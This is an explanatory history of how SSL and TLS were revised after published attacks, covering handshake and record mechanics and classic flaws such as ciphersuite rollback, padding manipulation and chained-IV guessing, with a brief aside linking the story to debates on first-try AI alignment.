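# How attacks drove the revision of SSL and TLS, from SSL 2.0 to TLS 1.2

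## What SSL and TLS protect and how a connection works

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and its successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), are protocols that encrypt and authenticate data travelling between two programs over a network. They are best known for their use on the web. When an address begins with "https", the browser and the server run TLS underneath HTTP, the web's protocol. Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, released SSL 2.0 in 1995 and SSL 3.0 soon after. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, then took over the work and renamed the protocol. It published TLS 1.0 in 1999, TLS 1.1 in 2006, TLS 1.2 in 2008 and, after a very different design process, TLS 1.3 in 2018.

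From 2011 to 2016, researchers broke one feature after another of SSL and TLS, in versions up to TLS 1.2 that browsers and servers were using at the time. Critics had published many of the weaknesses years earlier. Engineers repaired the protocol after each break, and the web kept relying on it. This history bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think developers must align a very capable AI system (give it aims that fit human intentions) on the first attempt, because a failure could leave no chance to correct it.

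### What the protocol promises, and against whom

TLS sits between an application and TCP, the internet protocol that delivers bytes reliably and in order. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (Van der Merwe, 2018) lists the properties TLS should provide. Only the client and the server should know the keys, the server should be the one the client believes it to be, and neither side should accept a handshake that an attacker has altered. Once data flows, outsiders should not be able to read it, and the receiver should be able to detect any change to it. The server can also require the client to prove its identity, but websites rarely do this and instead ask for a password inside the encrypted connection. TLS does not prevent an eavesdropper from seeing the type and length of each encrypted record, or anyone who controls the network from cutting the connection.

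*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) assumes an attacker who can capture, modify, delete and replay messages. The attacker has substantial computing power but cannot obtain secrets from outside the protocol. Internet providers and the operators of café wireless networks are in this position.

On the web, an attacker who controls the network can also choose part of the plaintext and watch the resulting ciphertext. A page can contain JavaScript, and a script from one site can make the browser send requests to another. The attacker can plant a script in any unencrypted page the victim opens, or lure the victim to a page that already contains one. The browser's rules stop the script from reading the other site's replies, but the script still controls when requests are sent and some of their text, such as the path in the address.

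Attackers usually try to steal a session cookie. HTTP does not link a request to earlier ones, so after a login the server gives the browser a short random string, the cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request to that site. The server treats anyone who presents the cookie as the logged-in user, so an attacker who learns it can use the account without the password. Cookies are also convenient targets because they are short (van der Merwe's simulations used 16 bytes), stay the same from one request to the next, and sit beside text that an attacker can predict. A script can make the browser send the same cookie millions of times.

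### The handshake

A connection opens with the handshake, in which the two sides choose algorithms, authenticate the server and agree on keys. The algorithms come in named combinations called cipher suites. One example is TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA, which TLS 1.2 programs must support unless another standard says otherwise. In this suite, RSA, a public-key method, is used to exchange keys and authenticate the server. The data is encrypted with the cipher AES, using a 128-bit key and a mode called CBC. The hash function SHA-1 is the basis of the message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum that reveals tampering. Dierks and Rescorla define 37 suites in the TLS 1.2 document. Four of them provide no encryption, and six more use an anonymous key exchange that authenticates neither side, so the protection a connection gets depends on the suite chosen.

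A TLS 1.2 handshake with RSA key exchange and no client certificate runs as follows. SSL 3.0 and the earlier TLS versions use the same sequence, but SSL 2.0 uses a different one.

1. The client sends ClientHello, which contains the highest protocol version it supports, a 32-byte value (4 bytes of clock time and 28 random bytes) and a list of cipher suites in order of preference.
2. The server answers with ServerHello. This fixes the version, normally the highest that both sides support, and one suite from the client's list. It also contains a 32-byte value from the server.
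3. The server sends Certificate. A certificate links a public key to a site's name, under the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the link. The client checks the signature against the authorities it already trusts.
4. The server sends ServerHelloDone, an empty message that ends its turn.
5. The client creates a 48-byte premaster secret: two bytes that repeat the version number from its ClientHello, then 46 random bytes. It encrypts the secret with the server's public key and sends the result as ClientKeyExchange. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.
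6. The client sends ChangeCipherSpec, a single byte which signals that its next message will use the new keys. It follows this at once with Finished, its first encrypted message.
7. The server checks the client's Finished message and sends its own ChangeCipherSpec and Finished. Application data can now flow.

Between steps 5 and 6 each side computes the keys for itself. It first turns the premaster secret into a master secret, using a pseudorandom function (PRF) that stretches a secret into as many random-looking bytes as the protocol needs:

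```
master_secret = PRF(premaster_secret, "master secret",
                    client_random + server_random)   [first 48 bytes]
```

The plus sign joins the two values end to end. A second use of the PRF, with the label "key expansion", produces a block of bytes that both sides cut into four keys: one for encryption and one for the MAC in each direction. The client's Finished message contains 12 bytes calculated from the master secret and a hash of the whole conversation so far:

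```
verify_data = PRF(master_secret, "client finished",
                  Hash(handshake_messages))   [first 12 bytes]
```

The server's version uses the label "server finished" and also covers the client's Finished message. A correct value shows that the server could decrypt the premaster secret and therefore has the certificate's private key. The Finished messages also protect the negotiation. The hello messages travel unencrypted and without a MAC, so an attacker can, for example, delete the strong suites from the client's list. The client and server will then have hashed different messages, so the Finished value one side sends won't match the one the other computes, and the connection will fail.

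This check comes late and uses keys derived from the negotiation it is supposed to protect. An attacker who can work out the master secret in time can forge both Finished messages. Dierks and Rescorla therefore warn that the system is only as strong as the weakest key exchange and authentication algorithm it supports. For years many servers supported very weak ones, including those that used the export-grade keys that US rules in the 1990s required in software sold abroad.

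In a Diffie-Hellman handshake, the client and server both compute the premaster secret, instead of the client sending it encrypted. After its certificate, the server sends an extra message, ServerKeyExchange, containing a large prime p, a number g and g^x mod p, the remainder when g^x is divided by p. The exponent x is the server's secret. The client picks a secret y and returns g^y mod p. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(xy) mod p, which becomes the premaster secret. With toy numbers p = 23, g = 5, x = 6 and y = 15, the server sends 8, the client sends 19, and both compute 2. An eavesdropper sees p, g and the two exchanged values, but with numbers of realistic size there is no publicly known way to compute the secret from them in reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

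The server now uses its long-term private key to sign p, g and its public value together with the two hello values. The signature does not cover the name of the chosen cipher suite. The server also picks p, and under TLS 1.2 the client is responsible for checking that p is large enough. Diffie-Hellman can provide forward secrecy. If the server uses a new x for each connection and then deletes it, a thief who later steals the long-term private key cannot decrypt old recordings. With RSA key exchange, the same theft exposes every recorded session that relied on that key.

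The handshake has two variants, resumption and renegotiation. In resumption, a client and server that have connected recently skip the public-key steps and derive new keys from their old master secret and the random values in their new hello messages. In renegotiation, they run another handshake inside an already encrypted connection, for instance when the server now requires a certificate from the client.

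### How a record is protected

After the handshake, the record protocol divides the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes, optionally compresses them, and protects each one. For example, a record might contain the five characters `id=42` and be protected with the AES suite named above. AES encrypts 16-byte blocks, and this suite's MAC is 20 bytes long.

The sender first computes the MAC over the content, the record's type, version and length, and a sequence number. Each side counts records itself and never transmits the number. If an attacker deletes, repeats or reorders records, the counts no longer agree and the MAC check fails.

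Content and MAC together make 25 bytes. The last byte of the final block must give the amount of padding, which brings the total to 26, six short of two full blocks. The sender therefore inserts six bytes of padding. In TLS each of these must also hold the padding length, so the record ends in seven bytes with the value 6 (m1 to m20 are the bytes of the MAC):

```
Block 1 (P1):  i  d  =  4  2  m1 ... m11
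Block 2 (P2):  m12 ... m20  06 06 06 06 06 06 06
```

If the content had been 12 bytes long instead of five, the content and MAC would have filled exactly two blocks. The sender would then have had to add a third block of 16 padding bytes, each with the value 15.

Encryption comes last. If the sender encrypted each block separately, equal plaintext blocks would give equal ciphertext blocks, and an eavesdropper could see repetitions. Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids this by combining each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encryption. The combining operation is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender uses an extra block called the initialisation vector (IV). With E for AES encryption and D for decryption:

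```
Encrypt:  C1 = E(P1 ⊕ IV)     C2 = E(P2 ⊕ C1)
Decrypt:  P1 = D(C1) ⊕ IV     P2 = D(C2) ⊕ C1
```

The decryption formulas show that CBC alone does not prevent tampering. Someone who flips one bit of C1 in transit garbles P1 but flips only the corresponding bit of P2. The receiver can detect the change only by checking the MAC.

In TLS 1.1 and 1.2, the sender includes a fresh, unpredictable IV with each record, so the example takes up 53 bytes on the network: a 5-byte header, 16 bytes of IV and 32 bytes of ciphertext. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 instead use the last ciphertext block of the previous record as the IV, which an eavesdropper has already seen. The padding rules differ too. *The Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Protocol Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 2011) requires the padding to be shorter than one block but does not fix the values of the padding bytes, so an SSL 3.0 receiver cannot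 check them.

Cryptographers call this order MAC-then-encrypt. The receiver decrypts the record, reads the last byte, removes the padding and only then verifies the MAC. It therefore processes the padding before checking whether the record is genuine, and the MAC does not cover the padding. In the TLS 1.2 document, Dierks and Rescorla acknowledge that encrypting first and computing the MAC on the ciphertext is "the most robust method", because it is safe with any sound cipher and any sound MAC. They write that proofs for the TLS order exist only for certain combinations, including CBC with an unpredictable IV, but their summary of that proof covers only the plaintext and MAC and does not mention padding. TLS 1.2 also introduced authenticated encryption (AEAD), in which a single construction such as AES-GCM provides both secrecy and tamper detection.

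Stream ciphers such as RC4 don't use blocks or padding. The cipher turns the key into a long pseudorandom sequence of bytes, called the keystream, and the sender XORs it with the content and MAC. The more predictable the keystream is, the more an attacker can learn about the encrypted data.

### Flaws in the specification and bugs in a program

Programmers implement a protocol from a document called its specification, so a flaw in the specification appears in every program that follows it correctly. Repairing the flaw means changing the specification and getting clients and servers worldwide to adopt the change, often while they still need to communicate with programs that have not. A bug is a departure from the specification in one program, and that program's maintainers can fix it alone. For example, Dierks and Rescorla describe some TLS 1.0 servers that closed the connection when a client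 offered a newer version, although the specification required them to reply with the highest version they supported.

Bugs can still constrain other programs. Dierks and Rescorla note that clients may need several attempts to connect to buggy servers. In other cases it is harder to say whether the programmer or the specification is at fault, because the specification keeps a fragile construction that every programmer must handle with care. For example, TLS 1.2 programs must take essentially the same time to process a record whether or not its padding is correct. A programmer who gets this wrong has written a bug, but the care is needed because the design leaves the padding outside the MAC.

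### The five versions

The dates of the SSL versions depend on which text is counted. *The SSL Protocol* (Hickman, 1995), an Internet-Draft of April 1995, describes SSL 2.0, but an earlier text by Hickman is dated 9 February. The first draft of *SSL Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1995) appeared in December 1995 and the last in November 1996. The IETF published that last draft only in 2011, as a historical record. By contrast, each TLS version had a numbered IETF document, or RFC, from the start. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006) replaced the 1999 document, and Dierks and Rescorla's 2008 text replaced the 2006 one.

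| Version | Year | Authors and body | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | Hickman, Netscape | Internet-Draft, April 1995 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 (first draft 1995) | Freier and colleagues, Netscape | Internet-Draft, November 1996; RFC 6101 (2011) |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | Dierks and Allen, IETF | RFC 2246 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | Dierks and Rescorla, IETF | RFC 4346 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | Dierks and Rescorla, IETF | RFC 5246 |

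## 1994 to 1996: SSL 2.0 and its replacement by SSL 3.0

### Three months at Netscape

In 1994 Netscape was giving away its browser and hoping to sell web servers. Online shopping required people to feel safe sending credit card numbers over the internet. Columbia University's *TLS*, a set of lecture slides, describes some stronger designs and explains why a start-up could not build them. Encrypting every packet or every TCP connection would have required changes to operating systems, whose vendors had no incentive to cooperate. Digitally signed purchases would have required banks to link customers' certificates to their cards. Netscape controlled a browser and a server, so it put the encryption in those two programs. According to the slides, this was architecturally the worst solution, and its only advantage was that "it was doable".

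Netscape gave the work to an engineer, Kipp Hickman. *The Legend of Kipp Hickman* (Ristić, 2025) reports, on the word of former Netscape manager Ben Horowitz, that Hickman designed and implemented SSL 2.0 in three months. SSL 1.0 was never released to the public. In his specification of 9 February 1995, Hickman asked readers to suggest improvements. Navigator 1.1 included the protocol when it came out in March, so outsiders had at most a few weeks to comment before people were using it.

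Ristić also reports that Hickman told the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike in 2010 that the designers mostly had passive attacks (eavesdropping) in mind. Hickman said they then heard about the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone sits between client and server and alters messages or impersonates either side, and "we just threw that in at the end". The quotation is second-hand, and Hickman was recalling events from fifteen years earlier. Marlinspike's essay on the protocol's origins, *SSL and the Future of Authenticity*, does not include the remark, though it describes intense pressure at Netscape and limited knowledge about secure protocols. Hallam-Baker (1996), a mailing-list post written soon after the events, provides better support. Hallam-Baker recalled that the first design had not considered integrity attacks at all, and that it took a while to explain why they could matter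 more than eavesdropping.

In an appendix on attacks in the SSL 2.0 specification, Hickman calls the man-in-the-middle attack "impossible" because the server has a certificate. An impostor with a forged certificate fails the signature check, one with a genuine certificate for another site fails the name check, and one who presents the real server's certificate lacks the private key. This reasoning is correct for an attacker who pretends to be the server, but an attacker who lets the real server answer and edits the messages in transit passes all of these checks.

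### The flaws of SSL 2.0

An SSL 2.0 handshake opens with two unencrypted hello messages. The client sends a random challenge and a list of ciphers. The server replies with its certificate, a random connection identifier and the ciphers it accepts. The client picks one and sends a master key encrypted with the server's public key. Finally, the client sends back the connection identifier, encrypted, and the server sends back the encrypted challenge. These last messages show that each side holds the keys, but they don't confirm which ciphers the other side offered.

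An attacker can therefore delete the strong ciphers from the lists. The client and server each conclude that the other supports only export-grade encryption, so they settle on it. The closing messages still match because they contain only the two random values. Wagner and Schneier (1997) call this a ciphersuite rollback attack in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol*, first presented in 1996, and credit Dan Simon of Microsoft with finding it independently.

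The export ciphers were weak enough to make this worthwhile. SSL 2.0's export version of RC4 uses a 128-bit key, but the client sends 88 of those bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 secret. The 88 public bits stop an attacker from preparing one table of keys in advance and using it against every connection, but they don't hinder a search through the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values for a single connection. Hickman judged in April 1995 that such a search was "still outside the range of the 'random hacker'". On 14 July someone posted a recorded Netscape session encrypted in this mode as a public challenge, and at least two people separately found the key.

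SSL 2.0 uses the same key for encryption and for the MAC, so an attacker who finds the key can also forge data. In export modes, the MAC therefore has only 40 secret bits. Wagner and Schneier call this weakening unnecessary, and SSL 3.0 used 128-bit MAC keys even where the encryption had to stay weak.

The padding flaw needs no key search. When SSL 2.0 uses a block cipher, the record's unencrypted header contains a byte that gives the amount of padding. The sender computes the MAC like this:

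```
MAC = HASH(secret, data, padding, sequence number)
```

The hash function receives data and padding as one run of bytes, with nothing to mark where the data stops. Suppose the cipher works on 8-byte blocks and the data is `amount=1000`, which is 11 bytes long. With a 16-byte MAC in front, the sender needs five bytes of padding (written x) to fill the last block. An attacker changes the 5 in the header to a 7:

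```
                 padding byte   data          padding
Sent:            5              amount=1000   xxxxx
After the edit:  7              amount=10     00xxxxx
```

The receiver discards seven bytes instead of five and reads `amount=10`. The data and padding together are still the same 16 bytes, so the MAC is correct.

Other critics found more flaws. Hallam-Baker describes a proxy server by Simon Spero that exploited the lack of a firm tie between a connection and a particular site. A user could ask for one address and receive the home page of another, while the browser still displayed the key as intact. Microsoft's engineers found a flaw in how clients proved their identity. The client's proof did not depend on the strength of the cipher, so an attacker who had broken a weakly encrypted session could use the proof to log in as that client over strong encryption. The attacker could then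 reach sensitive functions that the server reserved for strongly encrypted sessions.

All of these flaws are in the specification, so a programmer who followed Hickman's text exactly would have reproduced them. The break that users heard about in September 1995 came from a flaw in Netscape's implementation. Goldberg (1995), in *Netscape SSL implementation cracked!*, announced that researchers had broken the browser's encryption by exploiting the routine it used to generate random numbers. Netscape could fix that routine without requiring anyone else to change their code.

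### Microsoft's rival protocol

Ten days later, on 27 September, Microsoft published a competing specification, Private Communication Technology (PCT). Hawk (1995) forwarded the company's press release to a mailing list. PCT replaced SSL's handshake but kept its record format so that a server could support both protocols. *The Private Communication Technology Protocol* (Benaloh, Lampson and colleagues, 1995) lists the repairs. PCT has separate MAC keys, which can be long even when the encryption is weak or absent. The client's proof of identity depends on the negotiated cipher. A new verify-prelude field contains a keyed hash of the unencrypted opening messages, so the client and server can detect a change to the cipher lists.

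PCT still has the padding flaw. It puts the padding length in the unencrypted header, and its MAC formula joins the data and padding without marking the boundary between them. Changing the padding length from 5 to 7 would therefore work on a PCT record too.

Netscape already had a draft of a third version of SSL, which Hickman and Taher Elgamal, the company's chief scientist, had written in June 1995. It contained a check similar to verify-prelude. Benaloh and colleagues pointed out that full compatibility with version 2 made the check useless, because an attacker could change the version number along with the ciphers and force the connection back to SSL 2.0, which had no such check.

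Hallam-Baker thought Microsoft published PCT to force Netscape to turn SSL into an open standard, so that Netscape could not change it at will and exclude Microsoft. Fixing SSL's technical flaws may therefore not have been Microsoft's main reason. By September 1996 Microsoft was offering developers SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0 and PCT 1.0 together (Microsoft, 1996).

### The redesign

Elgamal hired Paul Kocher to fix the protocol. Kocher had just finished a biology degree at Stanford, had spent two summers at the encryption company RSA Data Security, and was working alone as a consultant. Two Netscape engineers, Phil Karlton and Alan Freier, joined him. In *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (Yost, 2023), Kocher describes SSL 2.0 as better than many protocols of its day but not very carefully designed, and says people were breaking it regularly. The new protocol was meant partly to avoid further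 criticism in the *New York Times*.

Freier, Karlton and Kocher took perhaps a few months to design SSL 3.0. Karlton knew what Netscape's software could do, Freier wrote the documents, and Kocher made many of the cryptographic decisions "without any formal process". Kocher said, "I was trying to build a protocol that would evolve." *The SSL Protocol Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1996) lists its goals in order of priority: security, interoperability, extensibility and efficiency. The three wanted to be able to add new encryption methods without creating a new protocol, partly because a new protocol could introduce new weaknesses. Microsoft published PCT in September 1995, and their first draft of SSL 3.0 followed in December, although Kocher remembers PCT arriving just after SSL 3.0 was finished.

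SSL 3.0 introduced the Finished messages that TLS still uses. SSL 2.0's closing messages had returned only a random value, whereas Finished covered the whole handshake, so the client and server could detect an edited cipher list. The new record format also fixed the padding flaw by encrypting the padding length and including the data length in the MAC. An attacker could no longer shift the boundary between data and padding. But the MAC no longer covered the padding itself, as it had in SSL 2.0.

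None of this helps if an attacker can push both sides back to SSL 2.0, as Benaloh and colleagues had warned. Kocher's defence puts a signal in a part of the SSL 2.0 handshake that an attacker cannot read. Before a client encrypts the master key with RSA, it fills up the block with padding, which is normally random. A client that supports SSL 3.0 but is using SSL 2.0 pads the block with a fixed pattern instead. If a server that also supports SSL 3.0 decrypts the block and finds the pattern, it refuses the connection, because both sides could have used the newer version. Old clients are not affected because they use random padding, and old servers ignore the pattern.

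Wagner and Schneier explain that the defence works because RSA is the only key exchange in SSL 2.0. If SSL 2.0 had also allowed Diffie-Hellman, an attacker could have steered the client to a handshake with no RSA padding to mark. Session resumption also skips the RSA step, and nothing in the specification prevented a client from starting a session in SSL 3.0 and resuming it in SSL 2.0. Wagner and Schneier knew of no attack that used this, but they admitted "a distinct lack of confidence" in their analysis and advised servers to store the two kinds of session separately. They wrote that the issue would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting SSL 2.0. Many servers still accepted it in 2016, when the DROWN attack exploited this.

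Accounts differ on when SSL 3.0 reached users. A reader commented on a blog post that it shipped in Navigator 2, in 1996. The programmer who wrote the SSL 3.0 reference code accepted this in a reply, but dated the code to the summer or autumn of 1996. The April 1997 revision of Wagner and Schneier's paper still describes widespread deployment as coming soon.

### Wagner and Schneier's analysis

David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Bruce Schneier, who ran the consultancy Counterpane Systems, examined the SSL 3.0 specification while the IETF was preparing to base its own standard on it. Much of their analysis rests on the rule "authenticate what was meant, not what was said", which they named the Horton principle after the Dr Seuss elephant who means what he says. A MAC or signature on some bytes is not enough if the receiver needs other information to interpret them,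 because an attacker can change that information and leave the bytes alone. In SSL 2.0, for example, the MAC protected the data and the padding but not the padding length, which the receiver used to tell them apart. Wagner and Schneier credited an earlier version of the idea to Martín Abadi and Roger Needham.

In "Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol" (1996), David Wagner and Bruce Schneier tested the protocol against the rule that a MAC should cover everything the receiver relies on to interpret a message. They followed a record through the receiver's record layer, from decryption to delivery, and listed what each step depends on. They found one small gap, a version number in the record header that the MAC does not cover. They found more serious flaws in the handshake.

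#### The dropped ChangeCipherSpec

ChangeCipherSpec, the one-byte message that announces the switch to the new keys, is not part of the hash in Finished. Wagner and Schneier considered a connection whose cipher suite provides a MAC but no encryption, and an attacker who does the following:

1. The client sends ChangeCipherSpec and then Finished, which now has a MAC attached. The attacker deletes ChangeCipherSpec, strips the MAC from Finished and forwards the rest.
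2. The server has received no signal to switch, so it still expects unprotected messages. It reads Finished, finds the correct hash of the handshake and accepts it.
3. The attacker treats the server's ChangeCipherSpec and Finished in the same way.
4. Each side now accepts data without a MAC. The attacker removes the MAC from every record and can change the contents at will.

Strong encryption prevents the attack because the attacker would have to decrypt the Finished message before passing it on. With a 40-bit cipher, the attacker would have to find the key while the connection waited, which most people could not do in 1996.

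A receiver can prevent this attack by refusing Finished until ChangeCipherSpec has arrived. The specification may have required this check, but its wording was unclear. Wagner and Schneier found the check missing from a beta version of SSLRef, Netscape's reference code, and a programmer added it after hearing of the attack. They thought it safer to include ChangeCipherSpec in the Finished hash, so that security would not depend on each programmer remembering the check, but that meant changing the protocol.

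#### The key-exchange rollback

Their other attack defeats encryption of any strength. SSL 3.0 lets a server send a short-lived public key, signed with its long-term key. The short-lived key can be a set of Diffie-Hellman values (a prime p, a number g and the server's public value) or a temporary RSA key (a modulus and an exponent). The signature covers the numbers but not the kind of key they belong to. Each side infers the kind of key from the cipher suite, which the attacker can change during the handshake.

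1. The client offers a suite with temporary RSA keys. The attacker changes the offer so that the server sees a Diffie-Hellman suite.
2. The server accepts Diffie-Hellman. The attacker changes the reply so that the client sees its RSA suite accepted.
3. The server sends p, g and its public value, with a signature. The attacker forwards them untouched, and the client finds the signature valid. Expecting an RSA key, the client reads p as the modulus and g as the exponent.
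4. The client encrypts its premaster secret k (with its padding) as RSA prescribes and sends k^g mod p.
5. The attacker computes k from that number. Meanwhile the attacker completes an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange with the server, using a secret exponent of their own.
6. The attacker now knows the premaster secret on both sides, derives all the keys and forges both Finished messages. From then on the attacker can read and alter everything.

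The calculation in step 5 is easy because p is prime. To undo RSA encryption one needs a second exponent, d, that reverses the first. A genuine RSA modulus is the product of two large primes, and finding d requires knowing them, which is why only the key's owner can decrypt. For a prime modulus, d is simply the number for which g × d leaves remainder 1 on division by p − 1, and anyone can compute it. With p = 23 and g = 5, d is 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 = 2 × 22 + 1. If the client's secret is 7, it sends 7^5 mod 23 = 17. The attacker calculates 17^9 mod 23 and gets 7 back. (If g and p − 1 have a common factor, no such d exists. The attacker can still compute the possible roots, and the fixed format of the padded secret helps to pick out the right one.)

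The Finished messages do not reveal the attacker's changes in steps 1 and 2, because the attacker has recovered the secret that those messages depend on. Wagner and Schneier warned that flexible negotiation can leave SSL only as secure as its weakest key exchange.

A program could detect the attack by checking the message's length, because the Diffie-Hellman message contains three numbers and the RSA message two. The SSLRef beta made this check, but the specification did not require it. Wagner proposed extending the signature to cover the field that gives the type of key exchange, according to *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol*, USENIX's summary of his conference talk. TLS 1.2 still lacked this protection in 2008, and the Logjam attack exploited the same omission in 2015.

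#### Correct warnings and missed attacks

Wagner and Schneier were mostly pleased with SSL 3.0. They thought most of its weaknesses came from small oversights that the designers could correct "without overhauling the basic structure of the protocol". When Abadi asked at the talk how large a transaction Wagner would entrust to SSL, Wagner said it was probably acceptable for credit card payments. The analysis was informal, so it could expose flaws but not prove that there were no others. Other researchers soon applied model checking, an automated search through a protocol's possible runs.

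The value of some of the paper's advice became clear only later. Because the server chooses the Diffie-Hellman prime, Wagner and Schneier recommended that clients accept only values "from a fixed public list of safe values", in case a server had picked a prime with a hidden weakness. Browsers with a list of large primes would have rejected the 512-bit primes used in the later Logjam attack. Wagner and Schneier also credited Bennet Yee with observing that the lengths of an encrypted request and its reply can reveal which page a person has read, and they recommended random padding for every cipher.

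"Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol" was too optimistic about the secrecy of the records. It tested SSL 3.0 against two attacks that Steven Bellovin had published on IPsec, a protocol that encrypts individual internet packets. In the cut-and-paste attack, an attacker moves encrypted blocks to a place where the receiver will leak their contents. For example, if a secret were spliced into the host name of a link, the browser would send it unencrypted in an address lookup. SSL 3.0 resists this attack because the receiver detects the splice when it checks the MAC.

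The short-block attack applies when the last block of a message holds one byte of text and the rest is padding that the receiver ignores. The attacker replaces that block with another whose plaintext is known. If the text byte is right, the receiver sends an acknowledgement, and if not it stays silent. The attacker can find the byte in about 256 trials. Wagner and Schneier saw "no obvious short-block attacks on SSL", but they noticed that its record format was similar to the vulnerable one and called a modified attack "conceivable". They did not expect it to threaten web servers, which rarely encrypt such short blocks. In 2014 the web was threatened by the POODLE attack, in which the attacker replaces a block of padding in SSL 3.0 records and watches whether the server accepts them.

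"Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol" begins its discussion of the record layer by assuming that the encrypted data is trustworthy because the MAC authenticates it. But the MAC does not cover SSL 3.0's padding, which the receiver removes before checking the MAC. A false padding length usually makes the check fail, which protects the data's integrity, but the attacker still learns something from whether it failed. Wagner and Schneier could have found this weakness by applying their own Horton principle.

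Wagner and Schneier also mentioned, in a note to their diagram, that every record after the first takes its IV from the previous record's ciphertext. They did not comment on this feature, which the BEAST attack would use in 2011. Chaining records this way is dangerous if an eavesdropper, who has already seen that ciphertext, can also choose some of the text in the next record. Wagner and Schneier required the cipher to withstand chosen plaintext but did not consider how an attacker could use chosen plaintext against this chaining. They reported finding no active attack on the confidentiality of the SSL 3.0 record layer.

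## 1996 to 2008: what TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 changed and what they left

### The deal that created TLS

By 1996 Netscape had SSL 3.0 and Microsoft had PCT, and other companies did not want to support two incompatible protocols. Tim Dierks had written the SSL 3.0 reference code under contract to Netscape, and worked with Christopher Allen at Consensus Development. He later recalled that the company invited Netscape and Microsoft to a meeting to prevent a split. Barbara Fox represented Microsoft. Both sides agreed to let the IETF take over the protocol and standardise it in an open process, and Dierks became editor of the specification.

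Dierks recalled that, as part of the bargaining, the negotiators had to change SSL 3.0 a little so that the IETF would not appear to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work. They renamed it for the same reason. He thought of TLS 1.0 as SSL 3.1, and TLS 1.0 records contain the version number 3.1. In *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*, Dierks and Allen (1999) call the protocol "a minor modification to the SSL 3.0 protocol". Their draft of 6 March 1997, mentioned in O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities*, became an RFC almost two years later.

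Fox (2002) argued in *Internet TAO* that the deal left Netscape with no commercial reason to develop SSL, since the protocol now belonged to the IETF, and that this "froze the protocol specification in 1996". Vendors who adopt an IETF standard implicitly agree to make all later changes through the standards process, which protects users from disruptive changes but also stops any one company from improving the protocol alone. Fox had a reason to stress the neglect, because she still worked for Microsoft and wanted to show that someone else could now take the lead, but the dates mostly support her. The last SSL 3.0 draft appeared in November 1996, and the way CBC records chain together did not change until 2006.

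### Small changes in TLS 1.0

TLS 1.0 differs from SSL 3.0 mainly in these points:

- The record MAC is now HMAC, a standard construction that hashes the key with the message and then hashes the result with the key again. SSL 3.0 used an earlier variant of the same idea.
- The MAC covers the version number in the record header. This closes the small gap that Wagner and Schneier had found in the record layer.
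- The padding bytes have fixed values, and a sender may add up to 255 bytes of padding, plus the length byte, to hide how long a message is.
- Receivers have more error messages, called alerts, to choose from. One of the new ones, decryption_failed, reports bad padding.
- A new PRF derives the keys and the Finished values.

The PRF combines two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. It splits the secret into halves, S1 and S2, stretches each half with a different hash function and XORs the results:

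```
PRF(secret, label, seed) = P_MD5(S1, label + seed) ⊕ P_SHA-1(S2, label + seed)

P_hash(secret, seed) = HMAC(secret, A(1) + seed) + HMAC(secret, A(2) + seed) + ...
A(0) = seed          A(i) = HMAC(secret, A(i−1))
```

For a 48-byte master secret, MD5 runs for three rounds of 16 bytes each. SHA-1 runs for three rounds of 20 bytes each, and the last 12 bytes of its output are surplus. The designers intended the combined output to remain unpredictable as long as either hash function remained secure.

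Dierks and Allen also dealt with the dropped ChangeCipherSpec attack. They made it a fatal error for Finished to arrive without ChangeCipherSpec before it, but they still left ChangeCipherSpec out of the Finished hash. Wagner had proposed extending the server's signature to cover the type of key exchange, which they did not do. Nine of the 27 cipher suites in their document are export-grade.

### Testing guesses against a chained IV

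TLS 1.0 kept SSL 3.0's chained IVs, so an eavesdropper knows the next record's IV before the sender encrypts that record.

In 1995, months before the first draft of SSL 3.0, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had pointed out in comments on the IPsec proposals that CBC is insecure if an attacker can predict the IV and then choose the plaintext. In February 2002 the programmer Wei Dai noticed that SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, had this weakness. Dai had heard that TLS might have it too but had not read enough of the specification to be sure. On 8 February Bodo Moeller (or Möller), a developer of the free TLS library OpenSSL, replied that TLS had it. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) reproduces the exchange.

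Suppose the attacker has seen ciphertext block C(i) and suspects that the plaintext behind it, P(i), was x. Call the next IV V. The attacker gets the sender to start the next record with a specially prepared block:

```
Original block:    C(i) = E( P(i) ⊕ C(i−1) )

Attacker submits:  x ⊕ C(i−1) ⊕ V
Sender computes:   E( x ⊕ C(i−1) ⊕ V ⊕ V )  =  E( x ⊕ C(i−1) )
```

The two copies of V cancel, so the new ciphertext block matches C(i) if x equals P(i). Otherwise the blocks differ, because a block cipher never turns two different inputs into the same output under one key.

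For example, suppose a cipher has four-bit blocks, C(i−1) is 1010, the secret P(i) is 0110 and the next IV is 0011. The cipher's original input was 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. An attacker who guesses 0110 submits 0110 ⊕ 1010 ⊕ 0011 = 1111. The sender XORs this with the IV, gets 1100 again and produces the same ciphertext as before. A guess of 0111 would make the cipher's input 1101 and produce a different ciphertext.

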